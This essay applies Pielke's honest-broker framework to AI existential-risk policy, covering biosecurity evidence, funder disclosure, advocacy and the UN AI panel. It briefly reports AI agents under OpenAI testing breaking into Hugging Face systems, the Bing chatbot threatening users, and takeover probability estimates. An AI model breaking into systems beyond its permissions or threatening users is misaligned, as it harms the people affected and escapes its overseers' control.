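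The briefing becomes stealth advocacy if it is titled "What science tells us about AI and bioweapons", leaves out the trial and ends by presenting a licence as the obvious conclusion. An opponent of restrictions can also engage in stealth advocacy by quoting 5.2 and 6.6 per cent without mentioning how little the trial could detect.

An honest broker would give the minister both results and explain that both can be true because answering questions on a screen is different from keeping cells alive. The broker would add that the laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025 and doesn't measure what today's models can do. The broker would then present the options. The government could leave open models alone and fund a new trial, require developers to test models before release, license the most capable models, or make developers liable for disasters. It could also tighten checks on orders of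 synthetic DNA, which might help even if AI adds little to the danger.

An honest broker would present each option with its drawbacks and the beliefs that favour it, then leave the choice to the minister. The broker would explain, for example, that a minister who worries most about a small chance of a pandemic would lean towards licences, while one who puts more weight on open research would want stronger evidence first.

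### Funding and policy aims

Hong and colleagues also provide a good example of disclosure. They name their funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies. They say the funders gave input on the design but had no authority over it. Two funders, including the Forum, each had a representative on the advisory board that approved publication. Disclosing this lets readers judge whether the funders were too closely involved.

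GovAI's standard notice covers less. In Righetti (2025), *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, it states that the report went through double-blind peer review and represents its author's views, not the organisation's. This is useful, but the notice doesn't disclose who funded the report or what policy the author favours.

Disclosure is harder when a funder pays salaries instead of funding papers. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, Politico, October 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Some were already involved in negotiations over AI rules. Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention away from AI's present harms. The AI researcher Deborah Raji argued that a licensing regime would entrench a few large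 companies, including ones with ties to the funder.

A separate body, Horizon, ran the fellowship. The New American, a conservative magazine that relayed the story, quotes the Open Philanthropy spokesman Mike Levine as saying that Horizon was independent. Its founders had started the fellowship while working as consultants to Open Philanthropy, before they could set up their own organisation. Levine denied that the funder had a say in screening, training or placing fellows. If he is right, Open Philanthropy did not choose which fellow advised which senator, but it could still decide that Congress should have more people with this kind of training.

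Fortune (2023) wrote that the funder was "covertly wielding influence across Washington", but "covertly" seems too strong because Open Philanthropy publishes its grants. In 2021, Cremer and Kemp used its online database to add up $196 million for work on risks from AI. But a legislator who reads a fellow's memo would not see that database. The fellow passes the fourth check by telling the office who pays their salary and which policies they already support. The funding alone does not show that any fellow gave slanted advice.

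The same month, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described several new groups with links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Some of them pressed openly for limits on advanced AI. An official can adjust for open advocacy more easily than for a preference held by a colleague in the same office.

Funding can also affect which work researchers publish, and no disclosure statement would reveal that. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer (2021) wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over their paper, and that some senior scholars had tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders such as Open Philanthropy. She did not know whether the fear was justified.

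The replies were mostly friendly. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, said he was sorry and offered to help fund criticism of the movement's ideas. One grantmaker promised not to count the paper against its authors, and another commenter wrote that whoever had warned them did not speak for Open Philanthropy. A critic replied that the paper was poorly argued and asked whether the threat to funding was "real or imagined". Cremer's account is evidence of fear, not of retaliation. Fear could still keep a critical paper from being published, though this one was published, and Cremer and Kemp (2024) republished *Democratising Risk* as a book chapter.

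### Counting citations

Checking documents one by one takes time. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tried to measure something similar across 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal dockets, the files in which agencies collect responses to proposed rules and requests for information. They used language models to extract citations from the comments, then compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length. They also suggested which of Pielke's roles each type was playing.

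| Commenter | Citations relative to business | Suggested role |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 | Science arbiter |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 | Honest broker |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | Science arbiter |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | Issue advocate |
| Businesses | 1.00 | Issue advocate |

The counts usefully cast doubt on the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence, at least in public comments. The roles are much less convincing, because a campaign group can cite fifty studies in support of one ban, and a company can describe four ways to regulate without citing anything. Pielke would expect advocates in abortion politics to gather plenty of evidence for their side. The GovAI paper that 1a3orn examined also had many citations, but they added little independent evidence on biological weapons.

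Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not record which options a comment endorses, and that they did not examine how commenters used their citations. They call their measures indicators of a capacity to broaden or narrow the evidence, not direct measures of a role. Yet their data cannot support their statements that civil society groups "are acting as" honest brokers and that there is "clear evidence" of issue advocacy by businesses.

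Their result on self-citation is more helpful for the third check. 38 commenters made 54.8 per cent of all citations to their own organisation's work. They included 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions, so frequent self-citation is a habit of particular organisations more than of industry. A high rate is a reason to look for outside evidence, but it is not a failure in itself, because in a small field such as existential risk, a centre may have written much of the relevant research.

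The study's appendix names no existential-risk organisation, so nobody can use it to classify CSER, FHI or GovAI. Sorting them by sector would not help either, because it would label a university centre that lobbied for a single bill as a science arbiter, and an independent non-profit that did the same as an honest broker. To measure the roles directly, researchers would have to record which policies each comment discusses, which it rules out and whether its authors state which policy they prefer.

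## Whether researchers on extreme risks should be honest brokers

Existential risk seems to resemble both tornado politics and abortion politics. Almost nobody wants humanity to die out, so people share a goal and need facts, as in tornado politics. But they disagree about how likely the danger is and what they would give up to reduce it, which seems more like abortion politics. Pielke gives experts different roles in the two cases. The readings below are inferences from his definitions.

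### Tornado or abortion?

Of the extreme risks, an asteroid on course for Earth would be the most like Pielke's example of a tornado. Astronomers could calculate its path, everyone would want it to miss, and a science arbiter could tell governments when and where it would hit. Some politics would remain, since a failed attempt to deflect it might move the impact from one country to another.

Nobody can track a future AI system like that. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call estimating the probability of such risks "not meaningful" because there are no past data to calibrate the estimates. Ord, by contrast, puts the risk from AI at about 1 in 10. Pielke's test requires low uncertainty as well as shared values, so AI risk fails it even if everybody's values agree.

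People also disagree about values, and whether this changes their decisions can depend on how likely they think extinction is. Suppose a treaty would halve the probability *p* that AI causes extinction, but would also delay new medicines and restrict what people may do with computers. Let *c* be the value lost through these delays and restrictions, as a fraction of the value extinction would destroy. The treaty is worth having if *p*/2 is greater than *c*. Someone who puts *c* at 1 per cent will support the treaty if *p* is above 2 per cent. Someone who gives great weight to future generations thinks extinction would destroy far more, so might put *c* at 0.01 per cent and support the treaty if *p* is above 0.02 per cent. Both would support it if they believed *p* was 10 per cent, but only the second would if they believed *p* was 0.1 per cent.

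So the big choices, such as licensing AI developers, halting development or monitoring everyone who could build a weapon, belong to abortion politics. But some measures impose so little burden that people with very different values and probability estimates would all accept them, and debates about those can be much closer to tornado politics. It makes more sense to apply these labels to individual decisions than to existential risk as a whole.

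Pielke's procedure also seems too strict in reserving the role of science arbiter for tornado politics. A minister and an adviser who disagree about licences can still settle whether a screening program catches a particular DNA sequence.

### Pre-emption and the Iraq war

Pielke compares precaution in environmental policy with the Bush administration's case for invading Iraq. Adler, who finds the parallel "provocative and somewhat persuasive", explains that uncertainty is a reason to act in both cases. Saddam Hussein might have had weapons of mass destruction, and greenhouse gases might do enormous harm. Acting on either possibility requires large sacrifices that may turn out to be unnecessary. It is hard to persuade people to accept this, so politicians shift the debate to the facts and claim to know more than they do. In Iraq, Pielke writes, this "transformed intelligence into a form of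 advocacy". The exaggeration damaged the administration and its intelligence agencies, and made it harder for them to justify similar decisions later.

The case for acting early on AI has the same structure. Bostrom argues for pre-emption when he says that surveillance might have to be ready before a threat is clear. A researcher who thinks that a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe justifies licensing can say so, but then has to defend both the estimate and the burdens of licensing, which is harder than saying that science has shown AI is about to escape human control.

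The comparison with Iraq is imperfect, partly because a government can repeal a licensing law but can't undo an invasion. On the other hand, soldiers could search Iraq for the weapons, while no number of uneventful years can disprove a forecast of a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. People who exaggerate existential risk may therefore never be found out, which gives them less reason to be careful. Researchers can still argue for early action, because doing nothing can also be a disastrous mistake, but these differences are a reason to present it as a gamble worth taking and to be open about the odds.

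### The case for campaigning

Some scientists think that a grave enough danger obliges them to campaign. Alvarez's *What Role for Experts in the Climate Debate?* quotes the climate scientist Michael Mann, who wrote that staying quiet would be "an abrogation of our responsibility to society". Alvarez also mentions Albert Einstein, who began as something like a pure scientist and later spoke out against nuclear weapons. Urgency is a stronger reason to campaign about extinction than about most dangers, because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

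A second argument is that the world lacks political will more than it lacks research. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026) says that most policymakers have never heard of the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI, while most AI policy organisations worry about looking respectable. Alfour designed a lobbying plan for the campaign group ControlAI, so he has an interest in this diagnosis. The head of a French think tank made a similar argument in 2026, pointing to known safeguards that governments had still not required, such as screening synthetic DNA orders.

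The figures behind this argument are a 2025 estimate by the director of an advocacy group in Washington. He went through the websites of organisations working on AI governance in the United States, sorted their staff mainly by job title, and estimated that they had 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He compared this to a building site, arguing that a surveyor is useful to a thousand builders, but that if two friends have a year to build houses, neither should spend it surveying full-time.

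The French essay suggests having one or even three advocates per researcher. It takes its current ratio from the 2025 count, so the two are not independent estimates. The count is hard to check because its author did not publish the list of names. He left out the ten staff of his own group, which was running out of money. Counting them all as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. He calculated that allowing for the time researchers spend on advocacy would lower it to almost 3.

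The rough size of the imbalance is believable, but it doesn't show what the ratio should be. The building-site comparison assumes that people already know what to build. That may be true of DNA screening, but it is much less true of controlling an AI system more capable than its designers, where advocates might need more research.

A better argument for advocacy comes from Madison's view of democracy, in which factions check one another. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI between senior European Commission officials and outsiders in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Officials will mostly hear from the companies that sell AI if researchers who fear it stay out of politics.

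### What campaigning may cost

The climate researcher Tamsin Edwards, whom Alvarez also quotes, believes that advocacy by climate scientists has damaged trust in the science. The experimental evidence is mixed. John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed 1,235 Americans statements by a fictional climate scientist. Some statements only reported findings, while others called for action. His credibility suffered only when he called for more nuclear power stations. When Floyd Zhang (2023) told supporters of Donald Trump that *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president, their trust in the journal fell sharply.

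These experiments differ too much to compare directly, and neither was about AI, but they fit Pielke's view that institutions should be warier of taking sides than individuals should. A researcher at CSER probably risks less by calling for a treaty than CSER does by campaigning for one.

Advocates can also be wrong. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimated that the risk of an AI takeover would be about 45 per cent if the world kept trying as little as it does now, and about 7 per cent under a strong international agreement. The French essay used both figures to show how much political will could achieve. Greenblatt has since raised the 7 per cent to about 19. The agreement still looks well worth having on his new figures. The essay's author added a correction, which is easy in a blog post but not in a law or a slogan.

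The third worry is polarisation. The communication researcher Matthew Nisbet warned climate scientists that answering their critics on liberal blogs and cable news might only deepen the divide. AI had not become similarly polarised by mid-2026. By one count, 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats in Congress had by then publicly discussed human-level AI or losing control of it. Researchers could polarise the issue by campaigning mainly through one party.

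### Keeping quiet about one's real views

These costs are reasons to campaign carefully, but they don't make open advocacy improper. Pielke doesn't object to a researcher who says "I think AI could kill us all, and I want you to ban it". His framework is harder to reconcile with researchers who want a ban but don't say so.

The French essay describes such a case. About ten civil-society groups, most of which had signed a call for international limits on dangerous AI, sent a joint submission to an international consultation. The submission named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks, because the drafters feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would stop reading. The author's organisation declined to sign and sent a separate submission that named the risks.

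Leaving out a risk is not always stealth advocacy. If the groups asked openly for limits on AI, readers knew they were advocates, even if readers did not know the groups' main worry. A researcher who wanted to stop the development of superintelligence would be a stealth advocate if they gave a minister a briefing on cybercrime, presented it as neutral, and chose its contents to make a halt more likely. Many meetings fall between these two cases, with an adviser giving true but secondary reasons for a policy. The minister then can't weigh the main reason, and may drop the policy when the secondary reasons no longer apply.

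Some people in AI policy try to speak so that a listener who later learned everything they thought would not be surprised, though they don't feel obliged to open with their most alarming belief. This is a sensible test, and an adviser who passes it has probably not misled anyone about their role.

### Objections to the framework

Philosophers of science have long argued that scientists cannot keep values out of their work even when they only report facts. Richard Rudner (1953) pointed out that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much better evidence that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

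One reply is that scientists can report probabilities and let others decide which risks to accept. This helps, and it is roughly what an arbiter should do, but someone still has to decide which data and models are good enough to produce the probabilities. Data on existential risk are so scarce that these decisions may largely determine the result.

Casper and colleagues make a political version of this argument. In 2024 the governor of California, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, saying that regulation had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". A demand for strong evidence before acting favours delay, even if it sounds neutral, and the evidence itself is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what had gone wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Some harms are also easier for researchers to measure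 than others. And a record without disasters is weak evidence that the first one is unlikely, since the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded.

Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They also found that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had industry ties that the article did not disclose. This history shows that people can abuse such calls, but it doesn't show that everyone who makes one is stalling. Casper and colleagues also warn against treating those who call for evidence-based AI policy as a uniform group.

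Casper and colleagues mainly propose rules that would produce evidence, with 15 regulatory goals to help governments identify and study the risks. Without these proposals, their argument could justify acting on almost any fear. The rules suit an honest broker well because they add an option between waiting and restricting AI, though Casper and colleagues are themselves open issue advocates for them. Pielke's framework can accommodate this as long as a broker tells the decision-maker that the standard of proof is also a choice.

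Another objection is that there are too many possible policies to list, so a broker has to choose which to include, and that choice reflects the broker's values. Even a travel website decides which flights to put at the top. Cremer and Kemp, for example, complain that existential-risk researchers rarely consider stopping AI. No broker is perfectly neutral, but some lists are much fairer than others. A broker can publish the criteria, ask opponents what is missing and let the decision-maker add to the list. Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, would involve the public early. He thinks that experts and industry developed American nuclear power with too little public involvement and ended up with costly, unpopular reactors.

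In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a work in science and technology studies, Sheila Jasanoff examined scientific advisers to American regulators and found that advisers and officials negotiate where science ends and policy begins. Calling a question "scientific" gives scientists the authority to answer it. On this view, Pielke's roles are partly claims to authority, and experts who call themselves arbiters may already have won part of the argument. This is a good reason to judge an engagement by what the experts did and ignore what they called it.

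Adler thinks Pielke puts too much of the blame on scientists, because some laws force political disputes into scientific form. Under the US Clean Air Act, a finding that a pollutant endangers health obliges the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate it, so anyone who opposes the regulation has to attack the finding. The agency must act even if the required measures are a poor fit. In the 1970s it had to spend resources on lead from smelters, although everyone knew cars were the greater threat. A law that automatically restricted any AI model found to be "dangerous" would create the same incentive to attack findings, and researchers who tested models under it would have trouble remaining arbiters, however scrupulous they were.

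The last objection is that no individual can be neutral. The philosopher Michael Nelson notes that scientists express values when they choose what to study and whose money to accept, and this plainly applies to people who study human extinction. Pielke largely agrees, so he prefers committees rather than individuals as honest brokers.

### Panels that advise and members who campaign

This suggests a division of labour in which panels set out evidence and options, and their members campaign under their own names. Two international AI bodies come close to this arrangement. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other.

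More than 100 independent experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which grew out of a summit the British government held in 2023. A second edition followed in February 2026. The report covers what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and how well the available safeguards work, but does not recommend specific policies, so it is mainly a work of science arbitration. The part on safeguards clarifies some options, but the report does little to help a government choose between, say, licences and liability.

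The other body is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Under the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and produce an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They must disclose conflicts of interest and consider only non-military uses of AI. According to the panel's *FAQ*, the UN does not review or approve the findings. That gives the panel more freedom than the IPCC, whose summaries for policymakers need governments' line-by-line approval.

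Judging by the executive summary of its first report, released in July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) is also a science arbiter. The summary consists mostly of findings, for example that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which evidence may come too late for governments to act on it. Casper and colleagues raise the same problem, but the panel leaves governments to decide what to do about it. The summary does make a very mild recommendation, that realising AI's benefits safely "requires dedicated investments and policies". It mentions that dozens of governance instruments already exist but does not compare them.

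The first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI came closer to brokering. AI agents that OpenAI was testing in the summer of 2026 had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says that the brief does not predict a severe loss of control and reviews safeguards from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity. Yet it also declares that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is more dramatic than one incident can support. Tony Oweke, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, notes that such briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, so the panel should word them more carefully.

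Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, criticise the panel's July report for smoothing over disagreements that the panel is supposed to document. They add that the panel never explains why it gives more space to catastrophic risk than to the harms of existing systems, an emphasis that matches the research of some prominent members. They also want the panel to publish each member's interests. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Tucker and colleagues stress that they have found no evidence of capture. But a committee is less biased than an individual only if its members disagree and readers can see where they disagree.

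When an update to the *International AI Safety Report* appeared in October 2025, the AI entrepreneur Connor Leahy made the opposite complaint, that it left out superintelligence and existential risk. A panel can't satisfy both kinds of critic, but it can explain how it chose which subjects to cover.

Both co-chairs of the UN panel had campaigned for limits on AI before its members elected them in March 2026. Bengio signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, presented a call for international "red lines" on AI at the UN in September 2025. They did this openly, so it isn't stealth advocacy. Pielke has also combined campaigning with committee work.

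A chair's public statements carry more risk than an ordinary member's, because listeners may take the chair's opinions for the panel's. The climate scientist Susan Solomon, who co-chaired part of the IPCC's 2007 assessment, refused to say what governments should do about climate change. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that Bengio said, in the press release for the UN panel's July report, that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. An arbiter could say that. Ressa said that the forces driving AI forward would not deliver its benefits, which is closer to a political judgement. The clearest advocacy came from António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, who told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). Urging governments to act is part of his job, but he introduced the message with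 "The science is here", as though the report had settled the matter.

Solomon's silence may be too much to ask of people who believe that a catastrophe is close. Bengio and Ressa could instead say whether they are speaking for the panel whenever they speak publicly, and let colleagues who have not campaigned present contested findings. The panel could also do more brokering by comparing licences, compulsory incident reporting and a pause in development, with the costs of each and the beliefs that would justify it. This would not break the panel's rules, because the comparison would not prescribe a policy.
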